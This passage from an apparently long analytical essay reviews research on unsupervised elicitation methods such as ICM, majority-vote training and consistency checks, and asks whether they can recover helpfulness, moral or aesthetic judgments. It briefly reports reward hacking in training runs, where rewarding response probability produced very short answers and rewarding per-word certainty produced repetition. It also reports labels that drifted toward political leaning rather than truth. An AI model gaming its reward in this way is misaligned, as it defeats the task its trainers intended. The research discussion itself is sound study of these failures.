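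After the collapse on Alpaca, accuracy was 46%, which is close to guessing, as if the labels had come to follow something mostly unrelated to the raters' preferences. The search does not seem to have simply reversed the preferences, since reversing labels that are 75% accurate would leave 25% accuracy. Stopping the search at its peak would have avoided the problem, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which an unsupervised method is not supposed to have.

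A small detail of the prompt can change where a search starts. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the original prompts ended with an extra space. Llama models usually attach a space to the beginning of the next word, so when the text already ends in a space, they tend to continue with a number. After "The capital of France is" and an extra space, the model gave a distance from Spain instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples and more when it had randomly labeled examples.

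Larger training sets did not solve these problems. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points. Most of the unsupervised methods gained nothing or collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse, but methods that began with random examples or bootstrapping still did not benefit from the extra data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale. They suggest that large amounts of correctly labeled data teach the model something new, while unsupervised methods mostly bring out abilities it already has. For taste, that would mean that adding unlabeled poems cannot determine whose taste the model learns.

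### Majority votes and the 50% line

Research on mathematical reasoning describes this kind of feedback more precisely. In majority-vote training, a model answers a problem several times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. The program then rewards the responses that gave this answer and updates the model. The starting labels come from the model's own first answers instead of random seeds.

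Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derive how such training changes a model's answer to a single problem. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, with all wrong answers counted as one. The model gives an odd number K of independent answers, of which C are correct. On average, p then changes at the rate

dp/dt = η · p(1 − p) · E[± √(C(K − C)) / K]

Here η is the learning rate and E is the average over possible values of C. The sign is plus if the majority is correct and minus if it is wrong. The square root is zero when all K answers agree, because every response then gets the same reward and the program favors none of them.

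With three answers, only C = 1 and C = 2 contribute. Their probabilities are 3p(1 − p)² and 3p²(1 − p), and in both cases the square root divided by K is √2/3. The formula becomes

dp/dt = η · √2 · p²(1 − p)² · (2p − 1)

The last factor determines whether p rises or falls. At p = 0.5 the rate of change is zero, so p stays there. Above 0.5, p rises toward 1, and below 0.5 it falls toward 0. Models that start at 51% and 49% therefore end up assigning all their probability to opposite answers. Yang and colleagues prove that the same happens for every odd K of at least three.

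The derivation doesn't depend on what makes an answer correct, so it also applies when p is the probability that the model prefers poem A to poem B. A slight initial preference then becomes a certainty. The 50% threshold fits poems better than arithmetic because a comparison without ties has only two possible verdicts, so the winner needs more than half the votes. Wrong answers to an arithmetic problem may be scattered over many numbers, so the correct number can win with only 40% of the votes.

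Yang and colleagues propose training two models on each other's majority votes. Under simplifying assumptions, such as equal learning rates, both models converge on the correct answer if their starting probabilities of giving it add up to more than 100%, and on the wrong answer if they add up to less. For example, models that start at 90% and 20% would both end up correct. This helps with arithmetic because different models tend to make different mistakes. The most diverse version of this method averaged 49.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for ordinary majority-vote training.

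For poems, the theorem implies only that the stronger preference prevails. If one model prefers poem A to poem B with 90% probability and another does so with 20% probability, both end up preferring A. If the first model's probability were 70%, both would end up preferring B, because the second model's 80% preference for B would be stronger. Neither result shows which poem is better, and each replaces one model's taste with the other's.

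### Sharpening the first preference

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence. They prove that if the majority answer to a problem never changes, its probability converges to 1. The trained model then produces only responses that lead to this answer, in the same relative proportions as before. They call this sharpening because it strengthens an existing preference without adding information about whether the preference is right.

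In one test, a small model was trained on 25 math problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

In larger runs, with about 17,000 problems, majority-vote training at first raised accuracy as much as training on correct answers did. Later, accuracy fell while the model agreed with its own votes more and more. He and colleagues adjusted the settings extensively, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Runs on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, apparently because they changed the model less. Other rewards also failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each additional word lowers that probability, and rewarding low uncertainty per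 word led to repetition.

These failures could be harder to notice in judgments of taste. Benchmarks with known answers revealed the fall in mathematical accuracy. If a model starts labeling short poems as better because short texts are easier to predict, its labels can remain perfectly consistent, and there may be no answer key to check them against.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Sharpening does not explain all of He and colleagues' results. They also trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and its accuracy on other math problems still improved. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation based on how training combines many problems.

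A training step adds up the gradients from a batch of problems. Each gradient is a direction for changing the model's parameters. Because all the problems share these parameters, one problem's gradient has little influence even on the model's answer to that problem. Wilson and colleagues found that it accounted for less than 1% of the change in that answer at practical batch sizes. A wrong vote therefore does much harm only if the gradients from other wrong votes point in the same direction.

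The useful part of the update grows faster with batch size than unrelated errors do, because the gradients that contribute to it are slightly aligned. If B gradients each have length 1 and an average alignment of ρ, their sum has length √(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ)). For 256 unrelated gradients, ρ is zero and the length is 16. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 for correct labels on problems with a correct majority, which gives a length of about 41. In all five models they examined, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct labels, within measurement error.

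They then changed correct labels to incorrect ones to separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their pattern. The table shows the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite.

| Share of labels changed | Changed at random | Changed by a rule based on length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
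| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 are due to sampling error. The rule rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest incorrect ones. Random errors did not change the direction, but a similar number of errors that followed the rule eventually pushed the model away from the correct answers.

Training can correct wrong votes on problems the model has not seen. Of 66 difficult problems on which the model's majority answer was initially wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. But the updates from majority votes match those from correct labels only locally. On the full set of 500 test problems, the share with a correct majority rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with correct labels. The errors in successive steps were slightly aligned, so they accumulated faster than unrelated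 errors would. The training runs were short and used a single model.

The cancellation also applies to careless errors in judgments of taste. If a labeler who cares about imagery sometimes clicks the wrong poem, the mistakes are likely to be unrelated, and a large batch should average them out. Differences in taste do not average out. A reader who judges poems by meter would find the imagery labels wrong on half of the pairs, always for the same reason. These errors resemble the length rule more than random changes, and adding more pairs repeats them. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect self-generated labels to fail where many problems share an error, as with widespread misconceptions.

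Wen and colleagues found in an ablation that ICM's labels worked better as examples than equally accurate labels with random errors. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. This helps when that understanding is mostly right, as on their benchmarks. With poems, the same fit makes it easier for the model to learn whichever taste the labels reflect, including one that the first few random labels happened to match.

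## Experiments on helpfulness, poetry, morality and politics

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three kinds of pairs with asymmetry as the only constraint. ICM had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written, which of two Alpaca responses was more helpful and harmless, and which of two poems was better, where the "better" poem was always the one that contained the word "sun". For a given number of pairs, asymmetry allows the same number of labelings in all three tasks, but accuracy ranged from about 80% to chance.

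### One constraint, three results

| Task | Source of the correct labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with human-supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's gender | What the bloggers reported about themselves | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
| Helpfulness (Alpaca) | Majority vote of four raters | 68.0% | 65.5% (one rater per pair) |
| Poems about the sun | An invented rule | No better than chance | Not reported |

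On the blog posts, ICM's labels were almost as useful as correct ones. The model evidently associates some writing habits with men and others with women, and it identifies an author's gender more reliably than the human annotators, who were right about 60% of the time.

Wen and colleagues designed the poem task to be impossible. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and filtered them so that only one poem in each pair mentioned the sun. The prompt asked which poem was better, without hinting that the correct label depended on mentioning the sun. Chance accuracy doesn't mean that the model's labels were random. If the model had judged every pair by vivid imagery, and sunny poems had no more of it than the others, its labels would have matched the rule about half the time, as would those of a reader with excellent taste.

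Since the constraint is the same in all three tasks, much of the difference in results must come from the model's own concepts. Its concept of masculine writing fits the bloggers, and its concept of helpfulness partly fits the raters, but its concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The tasks also use different kinds of text, and the poems are machine-written. The most important other difference is that each blog post has a known author, while the correct labels for Alpaca come from a vote. Some of the 12-point gap between gender and helpfulness may therefore come from how the labels were determined.

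### What accuracy means for helpfulness

Accuracy on Alpaca is the share of pairs on which a label matches the majority of a small group of raters. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected preferences between responses to Alpaca instructions from 16 crowdworkers, who had each agreed with the researchers' own judgments more than 70% of the time in a qualification test. Even these workers individually matched the majority of three others on only 66% of pairs. GPT-4, with one prompt, matched the majority on 68%, the same figure that ICM reached on its own test set.

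Whether 68% is good depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs, as an original calculation shows. Suppose a program always picks the response that most people in a large pool prefer, and three raters drawn at random from the pool vote on each pair.

- If 74% of the pool favors the more popular response on every pair, a single rater matches the majority of three others about 66% of the time. The program matches it 83% of the time.
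- If the pool is unanimous on 32% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, a single rater again matches the majority 66% of the time. But now the program can't expect to do any better, because the vote on a split pair is a coin toss.

The best achievable score could therefore lie anywhere from 66% to 83%, so a score of 68% could be close to the best achievable or as much as 15 points below it. Adding a fourth rater doesn't change this range if ties are broken at random.

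ICM beat training on human labels by 2.5 points, which is more than the variation between runs of under one point. But each training label came from one person, whereas the test labels came from four, so the human training labels contained individual preferences and mistakes that the test labels partly averaged out. The result shows that the model's concept of helpfulness predicted the majority view better than a collection of single opinions did, but not that the model judges helpfulness better than people do.

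People agree almost perfectly when a judgment has a factual test. The raters for *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, checked whether a piece of work met specific requirements, such as a computed value within a given tolerance. Any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. Agreement is much lower when people compare overall quality. For *GDPval* (2025), experts compared work from their own occupations and agreed with one another only 71% of the time. They spent more than an hour on the average comparison, so haste is unlikely to explain the disagreement. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreement was 70% on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness, the two qualities that the Alpaca claims combine.

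Some groups agree more. The three annotators for *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, even though they could declare a tie. All three were doctoral students with research interests in computer science, so a more varied group might have agreed less.

People also disagree with themselves, so a single label is an uncertain record even of one person's taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

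In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that much disagreement has recognizable causes, so it is not all noise of this kind, which a majority vote would mostly remove. They examined two large datasets of preference pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. The table gives the causes the researchers identified in samples of these pairs. A pair could have several causes.

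| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. An annotator could prefer either without making a mistake. Classifying the causes of such disagreements also involved some judgment, since the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about them.

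Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models favored one response almost as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed. ICM's labels can't represent such a dispute, since the exactly-one rule requires one response in each pair to be labeled better. An ICM label that differs from the majority on a disputed pair counts as an error, although it may match the preference of a sizable minority of raters.

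### Why the constraint matters most on Alpaca

Wen and colleagues also ran contrast-consistent search on three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Contrast-consistent search | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca (helpfulness) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

The scores for contrast-consistent search are generous, because the researchers used the correct labels to choose both the best layer of the model and the better of the probe's two readings. Under the better reading, a probe cannot score below 50%, so 53% on Alpaca means it found almost nothing about helpfulness. This is expected from a method that looks for any feature satisfying a weak check. However, the comparison with ICM doesn't isolate the effect of mutual predictability, because a linear probe may miss abilities that a prompt full of examples brings out, and the leak in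 TruthfulQA's consistency check favored ICM.

Removing ICM's consistency constraint reduced accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, but the Alpaca labelings almost always collapsed to a single label. The constraint therefore seems to have mattered most on Alpaca, even though it rules out very little there.

The two findings are compatible because the constraint prevents one particular failure but does not influence what the labels are about. Suppose a dataset contains 50 preference pairs, each stated both ways. If all 100 claims are labeled True, the model might predict each hidden label with probability 0.99, giving a mutual predictability of about −1. If the labels follow helpfulness, a subtler pattern, the probability might be 0.7, giving about −36, so mutual predictability alone strongly favors the useless all-True labeling.

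The penalty for inconsistency wouldn't be enough to change this. The all-True labeling has 50 clashes, each of which lowers its score by 2 points. At ICM's usual weight of α = 50, the labeling scores about −150 overall, compared with −1,783 for the helpfulness labels. The repair step prevents the collapse by forcing every pair to have one True claim and one False.

After the repair, labels have no clashes if they always favor the more helpful response, the less helpful one, or the longer one. As with the claims about lying and unit tests, only predictability separates these three sets of labels.

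The constraint is probably less necessary on TruthfulQA because the model labels the dataset's claims with more confidence. A few extra True labels in the prompt won't change a confident prediction that one answer is true and another false. On Alpaca, the responses give weaker evidence for either label, so an early run of True labels can spread to the whole dataset.

Wen and colleagues report that removing the constraint often left ICM's best results intact but made results vary more between runs. They suggest that mutual predictability also captures many probabilistic connections that no simple rule could state. For example, a labeler who prefers short answers to questions about cooking will probably prefer them for questions about gardening too. Such connections narrow the choice of labels, but they come from the model's predictions about people, and a labeler can violate them without contradiction.

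### An assistant trained on unsupervised labels

The largest test of ICM on helpfulness used the version of the algorithm that fine-tunes models instead of prompting them. The pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet labeled 5,000 pairs of outputs by judging the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 rounds of practice on math, coding and instruction-following tasks.

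A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants' responses to prompts from RewardBench, a standard test set. The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. During training, it also reached a given chat score about two and a half times as quickly.

This pattern may partly reflect the quality of the human labels, since the scores compare ICM's labels with them. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were especially good for math and code, where a careful rater can verify an answer. Consistency is a stronger check on arithmetic than on conversation, but ICM could not use the richer checks that math allows, because every claim compared two outputs.

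The higher chat score is also hard to interpret because it reflects the preferences of another Claude model, and the two models may share tastes that a panel of users would not. A direct test of the reward models was less favorable to ICM. With 5,000 training pairs, the unsupervised reward model picked the better response in RewardBench 79% of the time on average, and the model trained on human labels did better. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, one on chat and one on math, most of the reward models barely beat chance. The exception was the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels, which reached 66%. The human labels apparently contained information that the search could not extract from the pretrained model.

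When human labels were scarce, however, ICM did better. Its labels for 5,000 pairs produced a reward model that outperformed one trained on 512 human labels, by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 15% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Creative writing without objective cues

Helpful responses tend to be accurate, complete and free of obvious mistakes, so a model can judge helpfulness fairly well without any taste. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these cues. Their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres, including fiction, poetry and scripts. Twenty language models wrote the texts. The researchers discarded texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators then scored each text for creativity, from 0 for incoherent work to 3 for work fit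 to publish.

Ordinary reward models, which assign each text a single number, chose the higher-rated text only 52.7% of the time on average. Companies have trained such models on large numbers of human preferences, and Ying and colleagues note that the best reach 95% on tests involving safety, factual errors and instruction-following. Fourteen general-purpose language models, asked directly which text was better, averaged 53.9%.

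Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing, did better. One of them reached the headline figure of 81.8% on the English pairs, but the others scored far lower.

| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four ordinary models | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Generative, DeepSeek-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Generative, DeepSeek-Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 62.5% | 62.6% |
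| Generative, Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The fair comparison with 52.7% is the average of the six generative scores, 64.6%. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging creative work may require explicit reasoning, but their other results barely support this. Among the general-purpose models, those that reason at length had no advantage. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% on English, while a model without extended reasoning scored 68.7%. The Qwen2.5 model may have succeeded more because of its particular training than because of explicit reasoning.

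Some other figures need caution. Two of the four ordinary reward models have almost identical English scores in every genre, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out one of the two would raise the average by less than a point. Another of the four scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, too far above 50% to be luck, so not all of these models perform at chance level. The large swings between genres may be mostly noise. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that the category contains only 11 pairs.

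The dataset's labels also have limits. The dataset includes a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. Unless someone declares a tie, two of the three will always agree, so the dataset may include pairs on which trained readers were split, and a model that agreed with the third reader would be marked wrong.

ICM was not among the 21 models in the study, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. But if models trained on human preferences lose most of their accuracy when the factual cues disappear, ICM's 68% on Alpaca may also depend largely on the factual part of helpfulness.

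### Moral judgments

Moral questions resemble taste in that people disagree about them and few logical rules connect the answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) ran ICM on moral claims with four pretrained models. On about 2,000 everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels matched the crowdworkers' verdicts at least 81% of the time for every model. The labels were more accurate than the corresponding chat models' answers.

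A second benchmark, ETHICS, has separate parts for different approaches to morality. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct prompting and with ICM.

| Part of ETHICS | Example of a claim to label | Asked directly | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Feeding a neighbor's dog expired meat was clearly wrong. | 65% | 86% |
| Deontology and justice | Not being in the mood is a reasonable excuse for not preparing for a meeting. | About 58% | About 80% |
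| Utilitarianism | Statement A is more pleasant than Statement B. | 52% | 60% |

The utilitarian part is the only one made up of pairs, and it improved least for the other models too. Accuracy on it rose from 76% to 82% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 49% to 60% for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. The Mistral model reached 96% on commonsense morality.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the small gains to the difficulty of utilitarian reasoning, which requires weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for different people. Their own example makes this doubtful. Both statements describe an afternoon spent playing hide-and-seek with a younger brother. In one, he giggles every time he is caught, and in the other, he gets tired enough to nap without whining. Deciding which is more pleasant requires almost no adding up of consequences and is much closer to a judgment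 of taste. The prompt may also have confused the models, since it first asks which statement is "more useful" and then presents a claim about which is "more pleasant".

Disagreement among annotators is not a good explanation either. ETHICS kept only items that several people labeled consistently, for example by requiring four out of five to agree. If people readily agree on the remaining pairs, noisy labels cannot account for an accuracy of 60%, and the models must have missed something that most people see. The explanation that Alizadeh and colleagues prefer remains possible, but a less salient concept would have the same effect. "Clearly wrong" is a common phrase with a fairly settled use, while "more pleasant" could refer to the narrator's feelings, the brother's or the reader's.

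The weakness of asymmetry cannot be the whole explanation. A claim about expired dog food has no counterpart in the dataset that could contradict it, yet claims of this kind improved the most. The model's prior was apparently strong enough to produce good labels with almost no help from logical constraints.

The filtering also limits what the high scores show. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have considerable moral reasoning abilities that ICM can bring out, but on ETHICS they tested these abilities with questions that had already been filtered for agreement. A model could score 96% by knowing what nearly everyone thinks, and the score would not measure how it labels questions about euthanasia or eating meat, where several positions are consistent and widely held.

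A third test, of social bias, combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 claims such as "homeless people have the right to defend themselves if accused of a crime". Direct answers from the pretrained models were wrong about 12% of the time, those from chat models about 10%, and ICM's labels about 4%. Coherence suits this task unusually well because the correct label for a given right is the same for all 213 groups, so a method that gives similar claims similar labels will remove most of the errors. Some of the errors may not have been bias, since people in some countries do not have all of these rights in practice, and all the models did better on claims that people "should have" a right than on claims that they "have" it.

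### Labels that follow politics

In these moral tests, the concept that came most easily to the model was usually the one the researchers wanted. Canavan and colleagues studied what happens when the two differ. They compared bootstrapping with several kinds of probe, including contrast-consistent search. Bootstrapping was the closest method in their study to ICM, which they did not run.

In the first experiment, each math problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. As a distraction, the prompt mentioned that a professor favored one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation points and other punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense changed accuracy by less than 2 points. The model presumably treats an expert's opinion as more relevant to the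 task than punctuation or grammar.

A more natural test used LIAR, a dataset of statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels mostly followed political leaning. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels still matched political leaning better than correctness. The only exceptions combined many probes derived from principal component analysis.

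The same thing happened with comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched the comment's toxicity at least as well as its explicitness. Bootstrapping, the method most similar to ICM, avoided labeling by the more salient concept here, although it had not with the political statements. These experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might follow the prompt more closely.

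A user who asked for true statements and received left-wing ones could discover the problem by checking some facts, but on a question of taste or value, the same bias could look like a legitimate opinion.

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods can detect questions with no correct answer. They mixed solutions to math problems with political value claims, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. Each method gave every claim a truth score, which for the prompting methods is the difference between the log probabilities of "True" and "False". A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low, and value claims in between.

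To measure this, they calculated how much of the overall variation in scores came from the math problems. With G for the math scores, P for the political scores and μ for an average:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

The value is 100% if every political claim gets the average math score, and 50% if the political scores are spread out exactly like the math scores. All the unsupervised methods scored below 60%, even though some of them ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. This experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model.

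Relative confidence can also be low when a method has not taken a side on any political question. For example, it is only 33% if the math scores have a variance of 4 and the political claims all receive the same score, 4 points away from the math average. Contrast-consistent search failed in roughly this way, by separating math from politics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapping instead failed by taking sides, and ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

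Labeling every liberal answer True and every conservative answer False is consistent, and so is the reverse. Both labelings are also easy to predict from examples, because political opinions tend to be correlated. The choice between them depended on the model's prior, and nothing in the labels showed that the answers were disputed.

### Predicting the opinions of a named group

The same bundles of opinion can help predict what a particular group thinks. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran ICM on survey questions with a prompt that named a country or a US political affiliation. The correct label was the group's most common answer. They then gave a chat model ICM's labels as examples and tested it on new questions.

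| Task | Examples labeled by ICM | Examples with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions in 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Opinions of Democrats, Republicans and Independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Preferences between two responses | 78.7% | 79.2% |

The last task resembles Alpaca, except that the prompt described the kind of person whose preferences mattered, such as someone who wants brief, factual answers or empathy and coaching. The 78.7% on this task is well above ICM's 68.0% on Alpaca. The datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but a higher score makes sense because judging which of two responses is more "brief and factual" is partly a matter of counting words.

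As in the earlier experiments by Wen and colleagues, the labels' coherence mattered as well as their accuracy. When Mahbub and colleagues randomly changed ICM's labels to make them less coherent, while keeping the same number correct, accuracy on the survey questions fell by about eight points.

The benefit was uneven across groups. Predictions for Democrats and Republicans were significantly more accurate than when the chat model was asked without examples, but those for Independents were not, perhaps because an Independent's opinions are harder to predict from one another. Accuracy rose a great deal for Turkey and Jordan, did not change significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues warn that the pretraining text may misrepresent the majority opinion in places with little presence on the internet. For those places, ICM may return a coherent set of opinions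 that few people there hold.

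## What extra information narrows the answer

Many labelings pass the consistency checks, so anyone who wants a particular one has to give the program more information, such as extra comparisons, a list of criteria, a named standard or some human labels. Each of these rules out some labelings, but each also depends on a choice that the consistency checks don't determine. Another option is to record how opinions divide instead of seeking a single verdict.

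### Comparing the same items repeatedly

When a dataset compares the same few poems with one another, transitivity rules out most patterns of labels. This helps only if the judge's verdicts are mostly transitive, and language models' verdicts often aren't. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models judge responses to AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for testing assistants. For each instruction, the judge compared three assistants' responses pair by pair, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the three verdicts broke transitivity.

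| Quality of the three assistants | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best one clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. On more than 96% of the instructions, at least one of its preferences depended on which response came first. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, all somewhat newer judges. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that weaker judges generally produce more cycles.

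A low cycle rate is still poor evidence of good judgment, since a judge that always chose the longer summary would never produce a cycle. In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured three kinds of consistency: how often a group of items is free of cycles, how often a verdict stays the same when the items are presented in a different order, and how often the answer reverses when the question is reversed (from "better" to "worse", for example). Mistral-7B's verdicts were free of cycles in 95.1% of groups of five summaries, but matched human verdicts on only 63.6% of pairs. GPT-3.5's verdicts were free of cycles less often (82.5%) but matched human verdicts slightly more often (66.3%).

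Liu and colleagues found that asking models to reason before judging summaries made cycles more common in all ten models they tested. They suspect that the models applied different standards to different pairs when reasoning. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that most inconsistency comes from close pairs, which often matter least for recovering an overall ranking. With poems, though, users may want the most help with close pairs.

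### What repairing the cycles achieves

The usual repair is to fit a single ranking to all the verdicts. Xu and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score θ and sets the probability that item i beats item j to 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)). Sorting by score always produces an order, even if the verdicts contain many cycles. They compared 20 assistants with one another and ranked them this way. The ranking had a 96.4% rank correlation with human votes, compared with 95.0% for a ranking based on comparisons with one fixed opponent. This improvement is useful for a leaderboard, which averages over hundreds of instructions, but it doesn't show that the repair corrected any particular verdict.

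*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) filtered a judge's training data instead. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared responses from 14 assistants. Where responses formed a cycle, a program ranked them by number of wins and deleted the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, which removed about 20% of the data. Small judges trained on the remaining verdicts placed 50.5% of the test responses in cycles, compared with 64.3% for judges trained on all the verdicts. Agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Earlier work by Liu and colleagues had also made a judge more transitive without bringing it closer to human verdicts.

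The percentages in *ELSPR* are high partly because they count responses rather than groups of three. With seven responses to a question, a single cycle of three involves 43% of them. The measure also counts a verdict as a tie if it changes with the order of presentation, and it treats ties as equality. It would therefore count Chang's reasonable judgments about the coffee and the two teas as a cycle. *TrustJudge* (2025) also classes such patterns of ties as irrational.

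Even a successful repair can produce the wrong order, as the rankings of Ana, Ben and Cleo show. Their majority verdicts put A over B, B over C and C over A. Reversing any one of these removes the cycle:

- Reversing "C over A" gives A, B, C, which is Ana's ranking.
- Reversing "A over B" gives B, C, A, which is Ben's.
- Reversing "B over C" gives C, A, B, which is Cleo's.

Each poem has one win and one loss, so counting wins does not favor any repair. The rule used to break the tie also determines whose taste the labels reflect.

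Something similar may happen inside a single model. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were matters of judgment (which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should sacrifice) and two were factual (which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life). They first tested whether random noise around one ranking could explain the cycles. Under that explanation, a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than noise would explain, even when the prompt and the order of presentation stayed fixed.

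Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture in which the model picks one of up to five rankings at random before each comparison. In most cases, this predicted verdicts on new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes. Human answers to the moral dilemmas also formed a mixture. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense. A single ranking fitted to such answers blends these two moral views and may represent neither.

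However, a model can have several hidden rankings without having several standards. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its components and 41st in the main one, which is confusion about Denver. A census can settle Denver's rank, but for jokes and dilemmas, someone has to decide whether a second ranking is a mistake or a point of view. Chawla and colleagues have no independent evidence yet that their components correspond to anything inside the models.

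### Splitting quality into criteria

Criteria can rule out orders that transitivity allows. Suppose a program rates poems as strong or weak on imagery and meter. It applies a dominance rule, which ranks one poem above another if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. There are four kinds of poem: strong on both, strong only on imagery, strong only on meter, and weak on both. Four poems, one of each kind, have 24 possible orders. Dominance puts the poem that is strong on both first and the poem that is weak on both last. The other two can go in either order, so two orders remain.

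With three levels per criterion, there are nine kinds of poem, and the rule allows 42 of the 362,880 possible orders. It determines which poem ranks higher in 27 of the 36 pairs. In each of the other nine, one poem has better imagery and the other has better meter. Further assumptions reduce the number of possible orders, as the table shows. These calculations are original and assume that no two poems tie.

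| Assumption added | Orders left | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 362,880 | Nothing |
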